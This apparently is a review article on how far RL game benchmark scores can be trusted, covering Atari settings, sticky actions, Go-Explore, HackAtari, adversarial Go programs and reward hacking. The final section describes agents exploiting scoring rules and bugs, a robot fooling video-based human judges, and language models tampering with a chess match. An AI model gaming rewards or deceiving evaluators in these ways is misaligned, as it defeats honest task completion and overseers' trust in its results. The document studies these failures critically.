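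### Rainbow under standard settings

Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow under the settings Machado and colleagues recommended. The agent could use all 18 actions and got no signal when it lost a life, and the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one (sticky actions). With a 30-minute limit and 200 million training frames, as in the original paper, Rainbow's median fell from 4.20% of the human record to 2.61%, and its mean fell from 24.10% to 17.09%.

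The fall of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the combined gain of 1.8 points from Rainbow's six improvements to DQN when both agents trained under the new settings.

Some games changed far more than the median:

| Game | Rainbow, published score | Rainbow, standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Breakout | 417.5 | 173.0 |
| Space Invaders | 18,789 | 2,765 |
| Private Eye | 4,234 | 100 |

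In Boxing the agent was already close to the maximum and stayed there. In Space Invaders it lost about 85% of its score.

These figures don't show how much each setting contributed, because the team changed them all at once. The team also reported scores differently. The original paper used the score of the best agent found during training, while the new scores are averages over 100 consecutive training episodes, which alone would lower the result. The team's version of Rainbow also differed slightly from the original. Luck is less likely to explain the fall in the median. The team trained Rainbow five times on 14 of the games, and the median over those games varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. But most of the other games had a single run, so the individual scores in the table are less certain.

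Comparing a DQN score from an old paper with a Rainbow score from a newer one doesn't reliably measure the progress between them, because differences in settings and reporting may affect the scores as much as the difference in method does. Rainbow is still clearly better when both agents play under the same rules.

### Faster digging in Minecraft

Newer games have the same problem. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* introduced DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict what will happen in a game and practises on those predictions. It was the first to collect a diamond in Minecraft without learning from recordings of human players or a prepared series of easier lessons. To get one, a player has 30 minutes to collect and craft a sequence of 12 items, each needed for a later one.

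In the ordinary game, a player breaks a block by holding down a button. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which describes another Minecraft agent, says this takes about 60 attacks in a row, or 3 seconds of play. That is hard for an agent that chooses each action partly at random. Even if it attacks 95% of the time, its chance of attacking 60 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If blocks broke ten times as fast, it would need only six attacks in a row, and the chance would be about 74%.

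DreamerV3's developers changed the block-breaking setting for this reason, following earlier work. The main text of their paper reports the change but does not give the new speed. MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft tasks for AI agents, similarly lets researchers multiply the block-breaking speed. At ten times the normal speed, an agent with bare hands needs one attack to collect a log instead of the usual four or five.

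The change removes a difficulty that human players don't have, since they don't decide 20 times a second whether to keep holding a button. That difficulty has little to do with what makes the diamond task interesting. The agent still has to learn from very few rewards that it needs wood before a pickaxe and iron before a diamond. In the developers' comparison, several other strong methods reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. If those methods played with the same setting, the setting can't explain DreamerV3's lead.

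DreamerV3's faster digging affects comparisons with anyone who played the normal game. The DreamerV3 paper says experienced people take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, but they dig at normal speed. The actions available also differed. VPT, an earlier agent that could also find diamonds, learned from recordings of people using a keyboard and mouse, while DreamerV3 chose from 25 actions, some of which craft a whole item in one step. "Collected a diamond in Minecraft" therefore describes somewhat different achievements for the two agents, even apart from VPT's use of human data.

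DreamerV3's developers have since released their version of the game and proposed it as a standard benchmark. Its PyPI download page, *Minecraft Diamond Env*, lists the actions, rewards and time limit but not the block-breaking speed. Anyone who uses the package gets the same game as DreamerV3, but a team that rebuilt the test from the description could end up with a much harder one without noticing.

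### Which settings belong to the agent?

Machado and colleagues treat how often an agent acts as part of its design, provided that researchers count skipped frames as part of its training. This seems right, because a frameskip of 4 makes an agent repeat each action for four frames, which it could also choose to do if it acted on every frame. Researchers can fairly compare agents with different frameskips, just as they compare agents with different networks, as long as each team uses one setting for all the games or says that it tuned the setting for each game.

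Giving an agent another 25 minutes of play or making blocks break faster changes the game rather than the agent, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Researchers may still have good reasons to change these settings, but they then need to rerun the older agents under the new ones.

Life signals and reduced action lists are harder to classify. They leave the test game unchanged but give the agent information about the game that it would otherwise have to learn. A company that wants a good Breakout player has no reason to withhold this information. But in a test of whether one method can learn any game from the screen and the score, an agent that is given this information can't be fairly ranked against one that isn't.

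## Does a high score survive small changes to the game?

Researchers usually test an agent in the game it trained on, with the same levels, colours and opponents. Its score could come from skill at the game or from habits that work only in that exact version. To find out which, researchers change something small and test the agent again.

### Playing from memory

Most Atari games are deterministic, so the same moves from the same starting point always lead to the same result. The console had no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) starts every game in the same state. An agent can therefore find one good sequence of joystick moves and replay it without looking at the screen.

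Machado and colleagues tested how far this can go with the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit determinism. It works as follows:

1. It records every game it plays in a tree. Each branch is a move, stored with the screen and the reward that followed.
2. In each new game, it follows the highest-scoring path found so far. Now and then it makes a random move, which starts a new branch.
3. When the game ends, it works back from the last move to the first and updates the value of each move it played.
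4. It treats moves it has never tried as infinitely bad, so it never plans on a guess.

Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the update in the third step is:

value of a move = its reward + value of the best known move after it

In a deterministic game, the Brute needs to try each move only once, because the result will be the same next time. Each value is then a guaranteed minimum, since the Brute can repeat the path that earned it.

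After 50 million frames, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. It did worse than DQN in the other three games tested, including Freeway, where it scored 1.1 to DQN's 32.2. In an earlier test with different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. It had learned nothing about how to react to enemies, but a table of scores would not show this.

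### Sticky actions

To separate the two kinds of agent, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to ALE. On each frame, the game carries out:

- the agent's new action, with probability 1 − ς
- the previous action again, with probability ς

The usual value of ς is 0.25. When an action lasts four frames, the game repeats this random draw on every frame until the new action takes effect. A new action therefore starts on time in 75% of cases and one frame late in about 19%, and the average delay is a third of a frame.

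An agent that responds to the screen can correct for such a short delay, but a memorised sequence soon fails. If a sequence has 20 changes of action, and each has a 75% chance of starting on time, the chance that all 20 do is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first slip, the Brute may reach a screen that isn't in its tree.

Machado and colleagues trained each agent again with sticky actions switched on:

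| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix. In Space Invaders it scored 148 points, the same as the random-play score in the 2015 DQN paper. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and nothing in Space Invaders. Sarsa(λ), the older learning method, lost nearly a fifth of its score in each game, so sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that react to the screen.

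Because each agent had trained under the new conditions, this experiment shows what an algorithm can learn without determinism, but not how an agent copes with randomness that was absent from its training. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that tests this. An agent trained without randomness did much worse when they added some. An agent trained with randomness held up better but scored lower in the deterministic game, so a deterministic benchmark would have ranked the more robust agent second.

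### Why random starts are not enough

Before sticky actions, many researchers used no-op starts, in which the agent waits a random number of turns, commonly up to 30, before playing. Enemies are then in slightly different places when it starts, which prevents the simplest kind of replay.

Beginning each game with up to 30 idle turns gives only 31 possible starts. Everything after the start is still deterministic, so an algorithm like the Brute can learn a separate sequence of actions for each start. In Freeway, idle turns have no effect. Starting from positions that a human player reached adds more variety, but the agent can still memorise what follows.

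Other kinds of randomness last for the whole game but can be unfair to a good player. If the game sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one, the agent may jump off the pyramid in Q*bert, where one wrong jump loses a life. With sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead, an agent near the edge can probably stay safe by letting go of the joystick early. Machado and colleagues chose sticky actions partly for this reason.

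### The Go-Explore dispute

In 2018, an algorithm called Go-Explore started an argument about whether an agent should be allowed to use determinism in training if the test is not deterministic. Researchers at Uber AI Labs had built it for games like Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer has to cross many dangerous rooms between rewards. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) gives the best earlier average score as 11,347 points.

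Go-Explore first explores the game by repeating four steps:

1. Choose a position from an archive of positions already reached.
2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Make random moves from there.
4. Add any new positions to the archive, along with the moves that led to them. If a position is already there, keep the better route.

To decide whether two positions are the same, the 2018 version shrinks the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. Exploration uses no neural network and produces a list of moves as fragile as the Brute's.

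A second stage, which the developers call robustification, trains a network to imitate the best sequences while the game varies at random. In 2018 the variation came from no-op starts. The trained network averaged 35,410 points, three times the previous best. A version that also sorted positions by the explorer's location, level and keys averaged 469,209.

Critics objected that the comparison was unfair. The Register (2018) reported the view that the method worked because the game is deterministic. Go-Explore could reload a hard-to-reach position and try again thousands of times, while competing methods had to play through the game to get back there. Some of those methods had also been trained with sticky actions. The critics argued that returning to rarely reached positions is a large part of what makes exploration hard, and that Go-Explore had skipped it.

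The developers replied that nearly all simulators can save and restore their state, and that researchers often train robots in simulators anyway. They saw no reason to give up this advantage as long as the finished agent could handle randomness. No-op starts had also been a standard test for years. But they agreed that sticky actions were a better one, and they tested Go-Explore again:

| Version | Randomness in the test | Extra game information | Average score |
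|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 network | No-op starts | No | 35,410 |
| Same network, no further training | Sticky actions | No | 19,540 |
| Network trained with sticky actions | Sticky actions | No | 33,836 |
| 2018 network | No-op starts | Yes | 469,209 |
| Network trained with sticky actions | Sticky actions | Yes | 281,264 |
| 2021, exploration only | None | No | 24,758 |
| 2021, after robustification | Sticky actions | No | 43,791 |
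| 2021, after robustification | Sticky actions | Yes | 1,731,645 |
| 2021, without reloading | Sticky actions | Yes | 97,728 |

The original network's score fell 45% when it was first tested with sticky actions, but remained well above the previous best. Training with sticky actions recovered most of the loss. The 2021 results come from *First return, then explore*, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues. Their networks scored higher after robustification than the sequences they had learned from, partly because each network could learn from ten explorations and follow the best one.

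These tests address the complaint about test conditions but not the one about training. The version in the last row does more to address the second complaint, because its network has to play its way back to each position and the game is random throughout training. It scored about an eighteenth as much as the version that reloads, so reloading had been a very large advantage. It still scored eight times the previous best under sticky actions, which was 11,618. However, it had extra information about the game, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of agents that had to learn from the screen alone.

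The critics were right that the first comparison mixed two different problems. The developers were also right that reloading is a sensible way to train when a simulator allows it. A fair table would list methods that can reload separately from those that can't. (Some agents have also gained points in this game through a scoring bug, which is a different problem.)

The choice of human baseline also matters. Lehman and colleagues compared a score of 35,410 with 34,900 for human experts, a narrow win. Ecoffet and colleagues used the usual human figure of 4,753, and 35,410 is more than seven times that.

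Ecoffet and colleagues made a similar complaint about Agent57, noting that its developers had tested it under easier, mostly deterministic conditions. But their own evidence for beating human scores across Atari is also incomplete. They trained agents to handle randomness in only 11 games, because doing so takes a lot of computing power, and relied on other researchers' results to show that agents could already play the rest.

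### Agents that fail at easier games

Sticky actions reveal when an agent ignores the screen, but an agent can also watch the screen and rely on the wrong part of it. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. Their play gets worse when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves.

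*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests for such shortcuts by making games easier. If an agent does worse on an easier version, difficulty is not a good explanation. On a harder version, a lower score might only reflect the added difficulty, which would lower people's scores too.

The source code of the games isn't public, so the researchers wrote software called HackAtari that overwrites parts of the console's memory during play. It offers more than 224 variations of 33 games, including these:

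- In Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stop.
- In Kangaroo, the monkeys and the coconuts they throw disappear.
- In Space Invaders, the shields move one or three pixels to the right.

The team tested several well-known agents, including DQN and PPO, on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, so they could not have been replaying fixed sequences. The team used at least three seeds per agent and 30 episodes per evaluation.

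IMPALA, which trains on many copies of a game at once and has a larger network than the others, did best among the agents that play from pixels. Its interquartile mean stayed above the human level, but it lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games studied most closely. The other pixel-based agents lost more.

The team also tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen. Colour changes hardly affected them, because the list stayed the same. SCoBots, which choose their moves with decision trees built on such a list, lost only about 20% overall. But most changes to how a game worked still caused large losses for object-based agents.

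### How people coped with the same changes

For those 15 games, the team recruited about 130 people online, with at least eight for each game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, most of them by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the new version paid more for each robbery but had police cars that constantly chased the player. They fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. The researchers suggest people were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer existed. If the second explanation is right, people had overfitted to the original maze in less than half an hour. Their scores still fell less than those of any agent tested.

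An earlier paper on the software, *HackAtari* (2024), reported a similar result. PPO did worse on every variation tested, while people improved on all of them except the one for Boxing.

The comparison with humans favours people in two ways. People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They could also keep learning during the test, while the agents could not. Someone confused by the stopped cars in the first minute had 14 more minutes to adapt. A fairer comparison would let the agents train briefly on the new version, or count only each person's first attempt.

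The team chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and people seemed likely to handle them, so the results show that agents can fail on simple changes, but not how often a randomly chosen change would make them fail.

The researchers conclude that the agents had learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. That explanation fits Pong well, but Kangaroo less clearly. Punching monkeys earns points in Kangaroo, so an agent that learned to punch them was doing what it was rewarded for. Without monkeys, it has nothing to punch. Players who think the aim is to rescue the baby kangaroo can carry on as before, but the agent was never given that aim.

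A change that makes a game easier for people can make it less familiar to an agent. When the cars in Freeway are stopped, people can draw on what they already know about parked cars, but an agent that has only seen moving cars has had no reason to learn how to handle a row of stationary ones.

In all these cases, the original score is still correct. An agent that scores 30 in Freeway did get the chicken across the road 30 times. But its failure in the modified game shows that its skill is narrower than "can cross a road", which is a problem for anyone who used the score as evidence of a general ability. The failure matters much less when comparing two learning methods in the ordinary game, unless one relies more on shortcuts.

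### Separate levels for training and testing

Researchers can build this check into a benchmark by training agents on some levels and testing them on others. Atari games allow a limited version because the console had switches that changed the difficulty and mode of many games. Machado and colleagues made these settings available in ALE, and Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN agents trained in one mode did poorly in harder ones.

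The Procgen benchmark generates its levels by computer, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of, say, 200 levels and test it on levels it has never seen. If the agent completes 95% of the training levels but only 60% of the new ones, the gap suggests that much of its success depended on the particular levels it trained on. Training on more levels usually narrows the gap, because memorising each one becomes less useful.

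Testing an agent on new levels doesn't reveal a shortcut that works in all of them. In CoinRun, a similar game, the player runs to the right to collect a coin at the end of the level. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and found that agents often ran past it to the end. The agents had learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin had always been at the end during training, so going right had earned the same reward as going for the coin.

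Held-out levels test a trained agent. Bellemare and colleagues held out whole games, which can test the learning method itself. Later researchers sometimes chose their settings using all the games, and some tuned them separately for each game. Machado and colleagues warn that because only about 60 games are in common use, a method can overfit to the collection even if each agent trains from scratch. ARC-AGI-3 guards against this by hiding some of its games from developers.

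### Beating superhuman Go programs

In a two-player game, the opponent can change while the rules stay the same. The Street Fighter agents were an extreme case, beating one scripted fighter every time and losing to most others, but they had trained against only that fighter. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat KataGo.

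This program, called an adversary, played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but it had no access to the network's internal workings. It started with weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

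A second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, which is roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before moving. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

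The adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular mistake that KataGo makes. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional win almost every game.

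### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo playing with only 32 visits. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, with more practice on ring positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to resist it. For the third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause. New or retrained adversaries beat all three:

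| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used some form of the ring. Another adversary used a new trick to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. In this trick, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take back the stone it expected to. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead.

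The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Yet KataGo had to learn each variation of the ring almost separately, while people see them as much alike and find them about equally easy to deal with. A different type of network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only meets opponents like itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake.

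The result against the old adversary also shows how a robustness test can mislead. Anyone who tested the May 2023 version only against that adversary would have seen the adversary win none of 50 games and might have thought the problem was solved. The same could happen with HackAtari if developers start training agents on its published variations. A good result would then show that an agent could handle those variations, but researchers would need new ones to find out whether it could handle others.

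KataGo's superhuman rating is still accurate for the opponents it normally meets, and the program remains an excellent tool for reviewing one's own games. But a rating averages over many games, so it is a poor guide to how a program will do against an opponent looking for its worst mistake. If a program plays strangers for money, its performance against such opponents matters more than its average performance.

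## When do agents raise the score without playing the game as intended?

An agent can also raise its score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing what they meant the score to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. It differs from memorising a sequence of moves, because a memorised game can still be good play.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many of them in games. It describes two ways reward hacking happens. In the first, the points reward the wrong thing, so an agent can obey every rule and still miss the purpose of the game. In the second, the points are sensible, but a bug or gap in the program lets the agent avoid the challenge. Developers can correct bad scoring by changing the rewards, while fixing a bug usually requires changing the game itself. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge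 that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

### When the points reward the wrong thing

The best-known example is a boat in CoastRunners, a racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

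The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average, it still scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally. A results table would list the agent at about 120% of the human score without showing that it wasn't racing.

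DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best, unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, developers give every situation a value, Φ, and reward only the change in that value:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Here γ is the discount factor. If Φ is the distance a boat has covered along the course and there is no discounting, the boat earns 100 points for advancing 100 metres and loses them if it goes back, so a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat earns points from the targets on every lap and never loses them.

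In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. Agents often learn to let the coyote catch them at a precise moment, because losing a life then sends them back to repeat part of level 1. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that the agents earn more this way than they would on level 2, which takes a long time to master. They call the trick a local optimum because small changes to the strategy lower the score, although a very different strategy that included mastering level 2 would do better. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling scores more than even a completed race.

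An agent can also raise its score by repeatedly dying along with an enemy. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy, which makes many random variations of a network, plays the game with each and combines the best. In Q*bert, one agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the edge of the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned the agent enough points to regain the lost life and repeat the cycle.

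NetHack has a similar problem on a larger scale. In this dungeon game, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them on the game's points, which also reward killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

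### Exploits that do not raise the published score

Developers often add extra rewards during training, and an agent can exploit these without doing any better in the game. Whidden, a programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent left its house but stopped in the first town, where the moving water and flowers kept producing slightly different screens that counted as new. Its training reward looked good, but a count of its badges would have shown that it was not progressing. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring new screens to differ more from the old ones.

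Agents that practise inside a learned imitation of a game can also raise their score without playing as intended. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in a neural network's imitation of Doom, a shooting game, and it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from launching fireballs. Such a trick fails in the real game because it relies on errors in the imitation.

These cases waste the developers' time, but they mislead readers only if someone publishes the training reward as the result. The CoastRunners and NetHack cases are more serious for benchmarks because the agents were trained to earn the same points that people use to compare agents.

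### When the program has a bug

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a bug in Q*bert. After completing the first level, an agent began jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not move on to the second level, the platforms flashed, and the agent quickly gained close to a million points before time ran out.

This agent played 30 test games from slightly different starts, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The average score, 263,242, was not typical of the games in which the bug worked or of those in which it didn't. Two more training runs of the same method averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, and the best run of a rival evolution strategy averaged 12,775. These averages are the best guide to what ordinary play would have earned, although one of those runs may have used the trick of luring enemies off the edge.

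A team of researchers trained agents to control small groups of soldiers in StarCraft II. The rewards rose, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought for them, fairly competently.

Bowen Baker and colleagues saw agents exploit a physics simulator while playing hide-and-seek. The seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground. The hiders learned to shove ramps through the outer wall at a certain angle so the seekers couldn't use them.

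Language models have more ways to avoid playing a game if they can use the computer that runs it. Reports in 2025 described models that were told to win a chess match and tampered with the match instead of playing it. A win gained this way is not evidence of skill at chess. The flaw was in the test set-up, which let the models interfere, not in the rules of chess or in rewarding a win.

### The treasure room curse

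Montezuma's Revenge has the best-documented bug of this kind, which players call the "treasure room curse". Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player can collect gems worth 1,000 points until the game moves on to the next level. A particular sequence of actions keeps the player in the room indefinitely, and the gems keep appearing.

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) ran their algorithm's exploration stage 100 times without giving it extra information about the game. It completed level 1 in 57 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence of moves used the bug. Before training networks to imitate the sequences, they removed those that used the bug by keeping only sequences that had reached the highest level found in that run. This worked because an agent that triggers the bug can never leave for the next level. The resulting networks averaged 43,763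 points and completed level 1 in 99.8% of games, so the published score did not come from imitating the bug.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a bug that nobody had documented, even though researchers have used this game as a test for years. In the middle room of each level, an agent carrying a key can jump left from a rope and land against a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. The game takes the key and awards points. Another key later appears in the first room, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the trick forever.

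### What a gem is worth

The Go-Explore results make it possible to work out why an agent that maximises points would stay in the treasure room. In their best single game, with extra information about the agent's position and no time limit, Ecoffet and colleagues' agent scored 18,003,200 points. It completed 1,441 levels in 6,198,985 frames, which comes to:

- about 12,500 points per level
- about 72 seconds per level
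- about 174 points per second.

Thirteen gems are therefore worth more than completing a whole level at this agent's pace. Completing a level takes far more skill than collecting them. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that to finish level 1, the player has to visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms and collect at least three of the four keys, saving two of them until near the end.

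The loop also earns points faster than proper play whenever

1,000 / (seconds per gem) > 174

which is true if the agent collects a gem at least every 5.7 seconds. If it takes 3 seconds, for example, the loop brings in 333 points a second, nearly twice the rate of an agent that can complete more than a thousand levels. For a weaker agent the choice is even easier. If it usually dies on level 2 after earning another 2,000 points, the loop overtakes proper play with the third gem.

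Discounting strengthens the agent's preference for staying in the room to collect gems over moving to the next level. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that makes 15 decisions a second values a gem 3 seconds away at about 64% of its full value. An endless series of such gems has a present value of about 1,750 points. A reward 20 seconds away on the next level keeps only 5% of its value, so even 3,000 points there would count as about 150.

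### How many high scores depend on exploits?

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often agents use exploits. Dharna and colleagues chose surprising accounts, so their collection can't show how common exploits are. To find out, researchers would have to take a large sample of high-scoring games from published agents and check how the agent earned its points in each game.

How often agents exploit bugs varies widely between experiments. Go-Explore's best sequences used the treasure room bug in 89% of the runs that could have reached it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight games and described a bug in only one of them. It worked in about a quarter of one agent's test games. A method that searches widely and keeps whatever scores highest is probably more likely to find such bugs than one that gradually improves a single strategy.

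Some high scores cannot be due to a known exploit, because the agent never reached the part of the game where the exploit is possible. Before Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues knew of only one learning agent that had completed level 1 of Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations, and it did so in 10% of its runs. The bug in the treasure room, at the end of the level, therefore became a problem for the benchmark only once agents were good enough to get there.

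An exploit in one game can raise the mean a great deal while hardly changing the median, as DQN's Video Pinball score did. Similarly, the mean of the three Q*bert runs is about 95,000 points, nearly six times their median. Exploits are therefore unlikely to explain a high median across many games, but they could easily explain a high mean or a record in a single game.

### Scoring the same play by progress

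Measuring progress through the game provides some of the missing evidence. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) measures progress in Montezuma's Revenge by the number of rooms an agent has reached, which the software can read from the console's memory. After 50 million frames, a version of DQN with a bonus for exploring had reached 15 rooms, while one without it had reached two. This difference supports the claim that the bonus helped the agent explore, because collecting gems in a loop could not have produced it.

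A higher score doesn't always mean more progress through the game, even when nobody uses a bug. In earlier work, Salimans and Chen trained an agent on a human demonstration that scored 71,500 points without completing level 3. Some Go-Explore sequences completed level 3 but scored only 35,200 to 51,900. Ecoffet and colleagues think that completing level 3 made their sequences better training material, because every later level is almost the same and an agent that can finish level 3 can keep going.

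Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) decided that NetHack's points did not reflect real progress well enough. In *BALROG*, a benchmark that tests language models on six games, they replaced the points with a measure of progression from 0 to 100, based on data about the game. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5%. This figure made clear how little of the game the model had got through, while a total of several hundred or several thousand points would have meant little to most readers. Newer models may do much better.

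BALROG's measure rewards camping on the early levels less, but it doesn't show how many earlier results depended on camping. Finding out would require scoring the same games by both points and progress and checking how the agents' rankings differ.

### Does an exploit count as skill?

Agents that exploit a game are doing what their training rewarded. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, was not rewarded for finishing the race. Exploits can also be difficult to find. An agent has to get through most of a level before it can trigger the treasure room curse. Speedrunners, who try to complete games as fast as possible, also use glitches, and other players admire them for it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues count the discovery of exploits among the achievements of their method, and Ecoffet and colleagues point out that game companies would pay to find such bugs before releasing a product.

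One argument against counting exploits is that they don't test the ability the game was chosen to measure. Researchers chose Montezuma's Revenge because it requires a long search through dangerous rooms, and collecting gems in one room requires no such search. The first gem is good evidence that the agent can get through the level, but the next thousand add no further evidence. The comparison with speedrunners is also limited, because they know they are using a glitch and often rank such runs separately. Most of them could also complete the game without the glitch, whereas an agent's exploit is no evidence that it could.

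A score from an exploit is a real score, and it shows that the agent is good at finding points. But it is poor evidence that the agent can plan, explore or race, if the researchers wanted to test those abilities.

Deciding which tricks count as exploits is harder. DQN's tunnel through the wall in Breakout was also an unexpected way to get points quickly, but people regard it as good play. Within one game, Mhammedi and Cohan blocked the bug in the middle room but let agents wait for the first room's key to reappear instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. They call waiting for the key a feature of the game, partly because some levels can't be completed without using that key several times.

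A reasonable test is whether the trick helps the agent achieve the aim of the game. The tunnel helps to clear the wall, and waiting for the key helps to complete the level, but circling the lagoon and staying in the treasure room don't help in this way. Box surfing would pass this test because it helped the seekers to win, even though it relied on a fault in the simulator. The test also doesn't settle cases like the card that Epoch AI banned in Earthborne Rangers, which was a legitimate part of the game.

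### Watching the games

The simplest way to catch an exploit is to watch the agent play. Researchers found out what was happening in StarCraft this way, and a few seconds of video would be enough to show the exploit in CoastRunners.

A small sample of games can miss an exploit that works only some of the time. The Q*bert bug worked in about 8 games out of 30, so someone who watched one random game had a 73% chance of missing it. With five games, the chance would still be about 21%. Watching the highest-scoring games first is much more efficient, because an exploit that raises the average noticeably will usually appear in them.

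Viewers also need to know the game well. An agent collecting gems in a treasure room looks as if it is playing well, and the total score doesn't show otherwise. Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) report that one agent often passed 40 million points when they removed the time limit, and they present this as a result of skilful play. An agent may even learn to fool the viewer. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people judged from video whether a simulated robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped it.

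Software can check more games than people can. During testing, Mhammedi and Cohan's program discards any game in which the agent collects 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, the value of a gem. To block the middle-room bug during exploration, the program checks whenever the agent earns points whether part of the screen matches stored pictures of the room and whether the last four frames show a sudden movement near the rope. Filters like these catch only known exploits. The gem rule still lets an agent keep up to 29,000 points from 29 gems in a row. Discarding a game is also more lenient than giving it a low score, because an agent that triggered this rule in half its games would be judged only on the other half.

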